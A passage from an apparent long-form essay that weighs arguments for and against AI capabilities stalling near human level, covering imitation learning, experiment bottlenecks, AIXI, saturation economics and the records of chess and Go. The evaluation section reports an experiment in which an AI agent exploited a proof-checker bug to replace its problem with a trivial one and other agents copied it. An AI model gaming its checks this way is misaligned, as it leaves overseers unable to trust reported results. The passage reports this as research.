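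Genewein and colleagues also cite some evidence against this view. They say FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test keeps the best, have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms beyond their training distribution. A new algorithm is not necessarily a new concept, but there is no sharp boundary between recombining ideas and inventing them, and even Newton built on the work of Kepler and Galileo.

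A more modest form of the hypothesis concerns the physical world. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that language models can succeed at complex abstract reasoning but fail at simpler tasks that depend on physical experience, because words cannot fully replace a mental simulation built from seeing and moving. The direct evidence it cites that models make errors about space and physical causes dates from 2020, well before current models. If the weakness persists, it would matter much more for engineering and laboratory science than for mathematics.

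### The speed of experiment

A system that could form new concepts would still have to find out which ones were true. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck" and suggest that it could limit the growth of machine intelligence to the pace of empirical science. An AI might propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but chemical reactions take time, heavy objects move slowly, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip the experiment.

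How much this matters depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a project needs 100 days, half for thinking and half for experiments that cannot run any faster. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project still takes 50.5 days, so it finishes only about twice as fast. If experiments take only 10 of the 100 days, the project takes about 11 days, roughly nine times faster. AI research may be closer to the second case than much of biology is, since its experiments run on computers, although large training runs can take months. Mathematics needs almost no physical experiments.

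The need for experiments would slow progress, and could slow it a lot in fields such as medicine, but it would not produce a plateau in the sense of abilities that barely rise. Discoveries would continue at the speed of experiments, and a faster thinker could choose better experiments and run more of them in parallel. The need for experiments explains a slower climb better than a stop at human level, because people have to wait for the same experiments.

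### Lerchner's own argument

Genewein and colleagues base the abstraction barrier on the claim that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with reality. They cite Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), but that paper is about whether computers can be conscious and does not argue for a limit on what they can do.

Lerchner argues that a physical machine counts as computing only if somebody interprets its states. A chip passes through a series of voltages. Somebody has to choose to read these as ones and zeros, and to read the ones and zeros as prices or musical notes. The same series could represent a melody or stock-market data, and nothing in the voltages favours either reading. Lerchner calls whoever chooses the interpretation the mapmaker, and argues that a mapmaker must already have experiences from which to form concepts.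 He concludes that experience has to come before computation, so no computation, however large or complex, can produce it. He applies this to digital, analogue and quantum computers, but allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution might be conscious.

Lerchner's definition of a concept provides the link to the abstraction barrier. A program can sort thousands of images into groups and find what the members of each group have in common. In his view, the result is only a compressed statistical pattern, and to be the concept of red it would need to rest on the experience of seeing red.

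Even if Lerchner is right, the pattern might be as useful in practice as a concept. Suppose a program studied how objects move and found a hidden quantity, equal to mass times acceleration, that predicted their movement in new situations. Lerchner would deny that the program had the concept of force, but engineers could use its discovery to build a bridge. He says that AI can "flawlessly" simulate the rules by which people recombine concepts. He also accepts that a robot with sensors can connect its internal symbols to things in the world, and he describes highly capable AGI as a sophisticated tool without feelings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which surveys related criticisms of the idea that minds are computations, likewise summarizes his framework as a thesis about consciousness.

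This thesis implies a cap on ability only if a system without experience can't find the patterns that scientific discovery needs, and the DeepMind report doesn't argue that it can't. Its case for the abstraction barrier therefore rests mainly on how today's models learn, which is a weaker basis but easier to test.

### When people can no longer judge the answers

Reinforcement learning offers a way past imitation because it rewards results instead of resemblance to human text, but something has to score the results. A person comparing two answers to a difficult question can reward the better one only if they can tell which it is. If they can't judge either answer, they may choose the clearer or more confident one, and training will then make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Alhajir and colleagues point out that tests based on human knowledge would mark a genuine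 discovery as wrong. If 3 percent of a test's official answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score 97 percent, and training on that test would teach it to repeat the errors.

Developers need frequent, cheap and reliable scores that still measure general ability when they can no longer compare a model with people. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. A bad score may be worse than none, because a capable system will find its flaws. They describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested and tried to alert the organisers.

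The evaluation problem would not necessarily stop progress at human level, because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and anyone can see whether a repaired engine starts. Training can therefore continue at least until answers are too hard for people to check, which may be well beyond the point where they are too hard for people to produce. Some answers can be scored without an expert judge. For example, a forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, even if no meteorologist could have made it.

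For cases without such a score, Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI create new tests, letting systems compete so that each improvement makes the task harder for the others, or judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. They admit that it is still unclear how to combine such tests into a measure of general intelligence, and that feedback from open-ended goals is rare and slow.

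### Model collapse

Genewein and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues as evidence that repeatedly training models on unchecked text from earlier models makes performance plateau and even decline, an effect known as model collapse.

Chance alone can cause part of the damage. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new ones. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. A model trained only on the new documents would never see it and could not pass it on. Each generation loses more of the rare material, and common material takes its place. This process would not hold models at the level of the best human work, because expert knowledge is rare and might be among the first things to disappear.

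In this example, keeping the original documents in the training set ensures that the fact never vanishes completely, but it adds nothing new. To add something new, developers have to select the best output, as they do with machine-checked proofs, or have the model spend longer on each problem. Genewein and colleagues list several studies that have successfully used generated data with some form of selection or improvement. Model collapse therefore results from training on unselected output rather than from machine-made data as such.

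### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of a system that learned without human examples. It started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and played against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure used these suggestions to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's own suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and after many rounds AlphaZero played at a superhuman level.

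The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained levelled off at about the strength of a decent amateur, while AlphaZero outplayed the strongest chess programs of its time. Although the two projects differed in scale and in the use of search, they also differed in training. Zhang's models learned to match human moves, whereas AlphaZero learned from the moves and outcomes of its own games. The ceiling thus comes from training by imitation, not from machine learning in general.

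AlphaZero does not settle the other two arguments, because neither applies to board games. The rules allow a perfect simulation of the game, so experiments are not slowed by physical processes, and every game ends with an indisputable result. It is also hard to say whether the network formed new concepts. Its play went beyond human knowledge, but Stuart Russell's example of Go programs that lose to ordinary players suggests that a program can achieve superhuman results with an incomplete grasp of the game.

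### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, since it has far more room for new ideas than chess and people have worked on its open problems for decades. Genewein and colleagues mention several results from 2026:

- a proof from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, showing that under an outside force a solution can become infinite in finite time;
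- hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch;
- a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups;
- candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles always need exponentially more time as they grow.

The evidence for these results is uneven. Many of the manuscripts, and the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, are in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can read. A Lean check gives strong assurance that each step follows from the last, but it does not guarantee that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, or that the result is important. OpenAI itself warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). The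 attempts to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis are only candidate refutations, as Genewein and colleagues say.

Even if only some of the results hold up, they count against the claim that models cannot know more than the best human experts, because no expert had a proof of a conjecture that was still open. The results are weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier, because people posed the best-known of these problems and defined the terms in which the machines answered them, and a proof may combine known techniques in a new way. Better evidence of a new concept would be a machine-invented definition that mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier. But few human mathematicians ever produce such a definition, so the lack of one would not show that the machines had stalled below the level of a skilled professional.

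It is also uncertain how far this success will carry over to fields where answers are harder to check. AlphaZero's skill at chess was no use for anything else. Language models are more likely to transfer what they learn, because the same network handles every subject, and habits such as breaking a problem into parts or looking for errors are useful in law as well as algebra. But a proof fails if a single step is wrong, while a good legal argument or business plan depends on judgements about people and on facts that may never be fully known. Training on proofs gives a model no feedback on those judgements.

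Computers can check only some of the results of AI research. They can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model with less compute, and AlphaEvolve has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks. It is harder to measure whether a research programme is worth years of effort, or whether a new model is generally more intelligent or just better at the available tests. Machines could therefore far surpass people in parts of AI research while still relying on them to choose its direction.

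### Which limits a new method could remove

A plateau caused by imitation would be specific to an architecture or training method, and developers have already begun to overcome it by adding reinforcement learning. The abstraction barrier, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, would also be specific in this way but might be much harder to overcome. They suggest that AI may need to form concepts directly from raw sensor data and test them by acting in the world, which might take a paradigm shift.

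The barrier would be fundamental for computers only if forming useful concepts required conscious experience and Lerchner were right that no computation can produce it. In that case, changing the program or the type of computer would not help, although a machine built on different physical principles might still succeed. Neither Lerchner nor his DeepMind co-authors have shown that discovery requires conscious experience.

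The evaluation problem depends less on the design of the machine. Any learner, human or AI, needs some way to find out whether its ideas work, and no architecture can extract that information from a score that does not contain it. In most fields, results eventually show whether an idea worked, as when patients recover or die, or companies make or lose money. But the results may come slowly and be hard to interpret. An AI that designed a new pension system might have to wait decades to learn whether it had done better than a person would have.

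## The view that intelligence, or what it can achieve, has a limit near ours

If intelligence had a limit near ours, no new training method could end a plateau. People who suspect such a limit may mean that no machine can be much more intelligent than a person. Or they may mean that a far more intelligent machine would achieve little more than people do, because the world is hard to predict and slow to change. A machine that designed a perfect bridge in one second would refute the first claim but not the second, since builders would still need steel, cranes and a couple of years to build it.

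Hardly anyone defends either claim in exactly this form. Most of the arguments come from disputes about whether AGI is possible or whether its growth would be explosive, and they often imply less than they seem to about whether progress would stop near human level.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argues that no being could understand anything that people inherently cannot. He claims that people can explain anything that has an explanation, and he guesses that every true AI would be a person in the same sense, "a general-purpose explainer". He writes this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which is quoted at length in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*.

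Deutsch gave his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast. A brain can run any program a computer can, so it differs from other computers only in speed and memory. People can add to both, as they already do with pencil and paper. If somebody built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Some concepts might still be beyond our reach, however much speed or memory we had. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that any special hardware for grasping such concepts would be a kind of computer, so people could build a device that did the same job and connect it to their brains. He thinks that appealing to a realm only superhumans can explain is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

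Unlike most arguments for a plateau, Deutsch's gives a reason for machines to stop at our level. He thinks that people became universal, meaning able to explain anything, in a single jump, and he expects AI to do the same. After that jump, the range of what a mind can explain cannot get any wider.

But range is only one part of ability. An AI with a person's range that ran a thousand times faster would do almost three years of thinking in a day. Deutsch accepts that speed matters, and mentions route-planning problems that people could not solve in the age of the universe. His claim that people and machines are equal also depends on people upgrading their brains. If people could not do this as easily as developers add chips, AI would pull ahead in every practical sense, even though it would remain our equal in principle.

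Patel doubted that even humans all have the same range. He cited a literacy survey that put 21 to 24 percent of Americans at the lowest level, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether people at that level could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they lacked only the right software, meaning knowledge and habits of thought that they could in principle acquire. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to attribute to upbringing. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might be responding to an unmeasured trait that the twins share. If Patel is right, modest differences between brains already determine who can do original physics, and a larger difference could put machines well beyond all of us.

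Readers in the online discussion raised the problem of limited memory. One wrote that in kindergarten he could have learned every operation of Boolean logic without any idea what they were for. An adult with enough paper could likewise work through a million-page argument and reach the right conclusion without understanding it. A shortage of memory would then have the same effect as a missing concept. Deutsch's claim might hold for people with greatly enlarged brains, but most people would not call that human level.

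### Whether a computer can model a mind

Deutsch is sure that machines can match us, but Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines never will. They say that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best a computer could do to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only in part.

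An earlier version of the argument was about conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because it would have to reproduce how people behave in dialogue, which cannot be modelled mathematically and therefore cannot be programmed. They still expected dialogue systems to be useful. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument in the second edition of their book.

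The standard objection is that brains are physical. An essay from the Oxford Martin School argues that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to emulate any physical object to any level of detail. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) replies that this theoretical argument "establishes nothing", and that recent audits of test methods undermine the evidence from AI's rising scores.

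The objection does leave a gap, because an emulation that is possible in principle might need more memory than anyone could build, and knowing that a suitable program exists does not help anyone write it. But these practical obstacles are weaker than the impossibility that Landgrebe and Smith claim. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concludes that they show AGI to be impossible only in practice and with current mathematical techniques, and have not ruled out other kinds of theory. If he is right, new mathematics might end the stall, which would make it more like an architecture-specific plateau than a fundamental one.

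A machine also does not have to emulate a mind to equal it. AlphaZero beat the best players without copying anyone's brain. Even an inaccurate emulation might think well. A weather model diverges from the real weather after a couple of weeks, but the weather it simulates is still realistic. Similarly, a simulated mind that diverged from the original would think different thoughts, but not necessarily worse ones.

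The 2019 version is less convincing now, because language models hold fluent conversations and each model is a mathematical function whose parameters its developers can read. Landgrebe and Smith can call this partial emulation, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that a partial emulation can surpass people in some fields.

They argue that machines must remain below us, but their argument does not imply how far below. Partial emulations might stall early or keep getting closer indefinitely. Combining this argument with Deutsch's would not strengthen the case for a limit, because he assumes that a computer can do whatever a brain does, which they deny.

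### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some problems are so hard that even a vastly more powerful mind might do little better than ours. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A driver who has to visit 20 places and return to the start can choose among about 60 million billion routes. Some methods find the shortest route without checking them all, but their running time can roughly double with each extra stop. A machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more stops in the same time. If most important problems were like this, enormous gains in thinking power would bring small gains in results.

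Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. But the theory mostly concerns exact answers to the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well and take far less computation. People use them constantly. Delivery companies, for example, send out vans on routes that are good but may not be the best possible.

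The value of greater intelligence then depends on how good our approximations already are. If a dispatcher's routes are 5 percent longer than the shortest possible ones, a perfect planner could shorten them by only about 5 percent, so human performance on that task is already near the limit. Nobody can compute perfect play in chess either, but AlphaZero found far better approximations than any person had. Complexity theory limits people and machines alike, and it does not show which case is typical of science, medicine or business.

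### Universal intelligence and AIXI

A general ceiling on intelligence requires a general measure of it, such as the Legg-Hutter score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both co-authors of the DeepMind report, proposed it in 2007 as a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a world and a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

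Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, achieves the highest score any agent can. It initially treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward across the remaining possibilities. It explores when it expects the information to increase later rewards and stops when it has learned enough.

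No agent does better than AIXI on the weighted average across environments, though an agent built for chess could beat it at chess while AIXI was still learning the rules. AIXI's method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average, so there is a limit to how much any mind, however intelligent, can learn from a given amount of evidence.

On this definition, intelligence has a ceiling, but reaching it would take unlimited computation, so no computer can run AIXI exactly. Some programs approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, though the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal step in intelligence. People are also finite, so they are below the ceiling too, and the formula doesn't imply that they are close to it.

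Nobody can calculate how far people are below the maximum score, because the score is incomputable. Even a small gap might matter a great deal. Simple environments carry most of the weight, so a person could already earn much of the available score, and the small remainder could include most of advanced science. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity.

The physical limits that Genewein and colleagues list also leave room for intelligence above human level. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, but nerve signals travel more than a million times slower. They doubt that AI would stall at human level, and expect the level it reaches to depend on how far developers can increase effective compute.

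### Prediction and experiment

Machines could become far more intelligent and still not achieve much more, because some systems can't be predicted far ahead. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise by about 40.

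Compute has a similar effect. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in weather prediction. A superintelligence might therefore be only modestly better than today's meteorologists at predicting whether it will rain on a given day next month.

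However, people often get what they want without a precise prediction. Nobody can predict a year ahead which day a river will flood, but engineers who know how high it could rise can build a wall. A more intelligent planner might design a cheaper wall, or move the town. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that any AI could foresee the course of history, but it has much less bearing on whether AI could design better batteries.

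Even a far more intelligent machine would have to wait for experiments, including any that involve whole economies or societies. Genewein and colleagues add that building things takes time and energy, and that some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. But they also say it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular goal, such as curing ageing, is achievable.

### The intelligence-saturation model

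Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply the same reasoning to a whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. Intelligence covers everything that workers could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought, but they count as physical because somebody has to be there. Better intelligence makes physical work less wasteful, but once the waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing. For instance, AI can improve a school's teaching materials, but the school still needs teachers and classrooms.

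Their formula for total output is:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is physical capacity, I is intelligence, and τ is the weight on the physical part. The constant ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without more of the other.

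With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes:

Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If P and I both start at 1, output is also 1. If intelligence rises to 10 while physical capacity stays at 1, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. Another tenfold rise in intelligence brings output to 1.98, and unlimited intelligence would bring it only to 2. Similarly, faster thinking can at most halve the length of a project that spends half its time on experiments.

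These numbers are an illustration. Kording and Marinescu's own baseline has an elasticity of 0.6 and a physical weight of 0.2, which raises the ceiling to about 11. Other values change it far more:

| Elasticity | Physical weight | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Output with unlimited I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 32 | about 2 million |
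| 1.33 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 56 | no limit |

If physical capacity stays fixed, any elasticity below 1 guarantees a ceiling, so saturation follows from the choice of formula and elasticity. At 0.9 the inputs are still complements, but the ceiling is too high to matter in practice. The ceiling of 11 is only as reliable as the elasticity and physical weight used to calculate it. Kording and Marinescu say that nobody has directly measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical work, and they borrow their elasticity from estimates of how well capital substitutes for labour in American manufacturing. They chose the physical weight to illustrate a case in which automation first raises wages and then lowers them.

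Output could also grow a great deal before reaching the limit. An economy that grows 2 percent a year needs about 120 years to become 11 times larger.

Kording and Marinescu cite several kinds of evidence for saturation. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise. A study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their IQs were too low. Computers and communications technology added no more than 1 percentage point to annual growth at their peak, despite huge falls in the cost of computing. In Denmark, workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time.

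This evidence is consistent with saturation, but it has other explanations. People's IQs vary within a narrow range, and high earnings also depend on luck, ambition and connections. The savings from early chatbots may have been small because the chatbots were unreliable or because workers had not yet learned to use them. None of the evidence concerns machines that think much better than any person.

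The assumption that physical capacity stays fixed matters even more. If P and I both rose to 10, output would also rise to 10. American capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, and if physical capacity grew at that rate, the ceiling would double about every 21 years. Greater intelligence could speed this up by designing better machines, finding new materials and running factories with less downtime. If it raised growth in physical capacity to 20 percent a year, the ceiling would double in under four years. Much of today's physical capacity came from new ideas. For example, a combine harvester does the work of many people with scythes, mostly because of its design. Kording and Marinescu leave this kind of progress in physical production to future research.

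They do address the prospect of robots that can do most physical work. They argue that any tasks that still required people, because of cost or regulation, would become the new bottleneck, and that the same formula would apply with "human" and "machine" in place of "physical" and "intelligence". This is a fair point as long as those tasks remain important and machines cannot provide a substitute.

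The elasticity may change too. Video calls have replaced some business travel, and simulations have replaced some crash tests. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones, and say that people who expect unlimited growth from AI need to believe something like this. Businesses in an economy with far more capable AI would have strong reasons to find such substitutes, so an elasticity estimated from past factories is weak evidence about that economy.

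Saturation would also differ from a plateau in abilities, because AI could keep improving while the economy gained less and less from each improvement. It might still lead to a plateau if developers saw that smarter models no longer earned more and stopped paying to train them.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He disputes the assumption that growth would stay exponential or faster for long enough to reach that level. He doesn't call this outcome physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence.

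Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage. For example, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. Most versions of the hypothesis instead assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

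Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need very strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. World population, for example, had been growing hyperbolically, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Good ideas also get harder to find. A single bottleneck, such as one slow step in an algorithm, can hold back a whole process. Hardware eventually runs into physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

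Whether AI progress looks slow relative to the resources used depends on how progress is measured. Thorstad notes that exponential increases in compute have raised chess ratings only linearly. But on the standard rating scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. These linear gains took chess programs far beyond the human champion.

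Thorstad also finds the main arguments for explosive growth too weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and pointed to how much more Alan Turing contributed to computing than an average person could have. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries are still available, cannot show that the pattern will last. He adds that Turing's talent for design was distinct from his intelligence, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

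Bostrom's argument can be put as an equation:

Rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose that optimization power equals intelligence, I, because the AI does the work itself, and that I starts at 1. The result then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

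- If it falls as 1/I, growth is hyperbolic. Intelligence reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time and infinity after 1.
- If it stays at 1, growth is exponential, and intelligence reaches 10 after 2.3 units.
- If it rises in proportion to I, growth is linear, and intelligence reaches 10 after 9 units.
- If it rises as I², growth keeps slowing down, and intelligence reaches 10 after 49.5 units.

Bostrom derived hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls. He inferred this from Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years, assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad points out that research effort had risen greatly, which suggests that recalcitrance increases as technology advances. If so, explosive growth is unlikely.

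But intelligence keeps rising in all four cases, and even in the slowest it eventually passes any given level. It would stop rising only if recalcitrance became practically infinite at some level, and none of Thorstad's reasons implies that this level is near ours. He also says that diminishing returns may not be a great threat to research that goes only modestly beyond what is already known. His argument is therefore compatible with AI that passes human level and keeps improving for decades at an ordinary pace.

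## The view that nothing special happens at human level

Human level may just be the point that human evolution has reached. If so, there is no particular reason to expect AI progress to stop there, just as there was no reason to expect aircraft to go no faster than birds. People who hold this view can accept that AI progress will end some day, but they doubt that it would end close to human ability, because most of what limits a human brain does not limit a computer.

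### What limits human brains

Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs through about two billion cycles in the same time, according to figures from Bostrom cited by AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI. At 200 firings a second, a chain of cells can complete only about 100 steps in half a second. This fits a claim in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, that the brain cannot quickly perform any calculation with more than 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but a computer can do that and also work through long chains of steps.

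Human brains are also limited in size and energy. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and for most of human history people had to hunt or gather the food that fuelled their brains. A data centre can be the size of a warehouse and have its own power station.

Natural selection favors intelligence only so far as it helps produce surviving offspring. Once our ancestors were clever enough to dominate their surroundings, becoming cleverer may have brought them little benefit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could destroy humanity, points out in its post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that our brains can do astrophysics although evolution never selected for it. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

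None of these causes applies to a machine, so a machine's limits should lie somewhere else, though not necessarily much higher in every respect. A chip goes through many cycles to produce one word, so a clock ten million times faster than a neuron does not make thought ten million times faster. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement, such as playing noughts and crosses or writing down a phone number, which people can already do perfectly. AI Impacts adds that something physically possible can still be impractical to make. For example, nobody could deliberately recreate the exact pattern that the water in Niagara Falls has just formed. AI Impacts sees no such obstacle to building a superhuman mind, partly because current AI already does many of the things that human minds do.

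### What machines gain from more hardware

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. The first is faster input and output. Today's models can take in several books in seconds. The second is faster thinking, either because each step takes less time or because the system follows many lines of thought at once. The third is memory. Current systems have memorised large parts of the internet, and a machine can hold far more in working memory than a person can.

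The other three depend on an AI being software. It can move to a newer or more efficient computer. Developers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned on the job, so a new copy needs no training, whereas every new surgeon does. They can also pause or restart copies as needed. Copies can share what they learn, and if they are similar enough, they can even exchange the changes that training makes to their parameters.

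Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of digital systems. Analogue computation could use less energy, and digital systems have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. A record of somebody else's actions can be a poor substitute for acting oneself, which limits what copies can learn from each other. They also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people's slow communication is partly a strength. People can say very little compared with what they can think, so they have to compress their thoughts into abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form them.

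Most of the six advantages let a system do more thinking without improving the quality of that thinking. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so by his definition a model that ran a thousand times faster would be no more intelligent. Similarly, if a thousand copies of a model all lacked an idea, the group would lack it too. Genewein and colleagues call a plateau at or near human level unlikely "at least" for collectives and organisations of AIs. A single model could therefore stall at about the level of a skilled person while a large group of its copies did things that no person could do, just as a company can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone.

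### How machines passed people at single skills

Machines have already passed people at some narrow skills, so we can check whether their progress slowed on the way. Chess has the longest record. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about beginner level in 1957, with a rating of 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. If the ratings are comparable, that program would be expected to score about 98 percent of the points against Carlsen at his peak.

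Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year before reaching 2902 and about 47 a year afterwards. The figure for 1957 has no clear source, so a later starting point is safer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 1631 for the leading program of 1984, which implies a gain of about 58 points a year from then until 2006. On that comparison, progress slowed a little after programs passed the best human players, but it did not come close to stopping.

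*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to top human level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him.

Recognising photographs is a useful comparison because it is not a game. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained volunteers got between 11 and 26 percent of the pictures wrong, while a person who had practised got 5.1 percent wrong. These samples are small, but they give a rough human range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* summarises another long record, for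 draughts (checkers).

| Skill | Machines enter the human range | Machines pass or match the best people | Years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, rating 800 | 2006, rating 2902 | 49 | Rating 3558 by 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | A much stronger version within months |
| Draughts | 1952 | 1994 | About 40 | Perfect play by 2007 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012, 15.3% errors | 2015, 4.5% errors | 3 | Slower improvement to 2020 |

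Draughts has a ceiling, because no player can improve on perfect play, but it turned out to be above the level of the best human players. Progress in labelling photographs slowed after 2015, as it must when the error rate is already close to zero.

A medical case looks different. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018) covers programs that look for eye damage caused by diabetes. The first programs were just below expert level, but closing that small gap took about ten years. Programs in this field are usually judged against the combined opinion of several experts, so the test itself may make them appear to level off at those experts' standard.

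### What the narrow cases can show

These cases disprove the idea that human level is a barrier in itself. If it were, chess programs should have struggled to pass it, since people had studied the game for centuries, and the record is long enough that a pause would be visible.

Board games are weaker evidence about general intelligence, since most work lacks their endless practice and undisputed results. There is also a selection problem, because a list of skills at which machines have overtaken people leaves out any skill at which they stalled just short of human level. AI Impacts does mention robotic handling of objects, but robots were still slow and clumsy at the time, and performance far below human level is not evidence of a stall near it.

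The times in the table are not a reliable guide to the future either. The decades of work on chess included long periods when computers were very slow and few people worked on the problem. Labelling photographs took three years because a new method, the deep neural network, arrived just as programs entered the human range.

### Whether the human range is narrow

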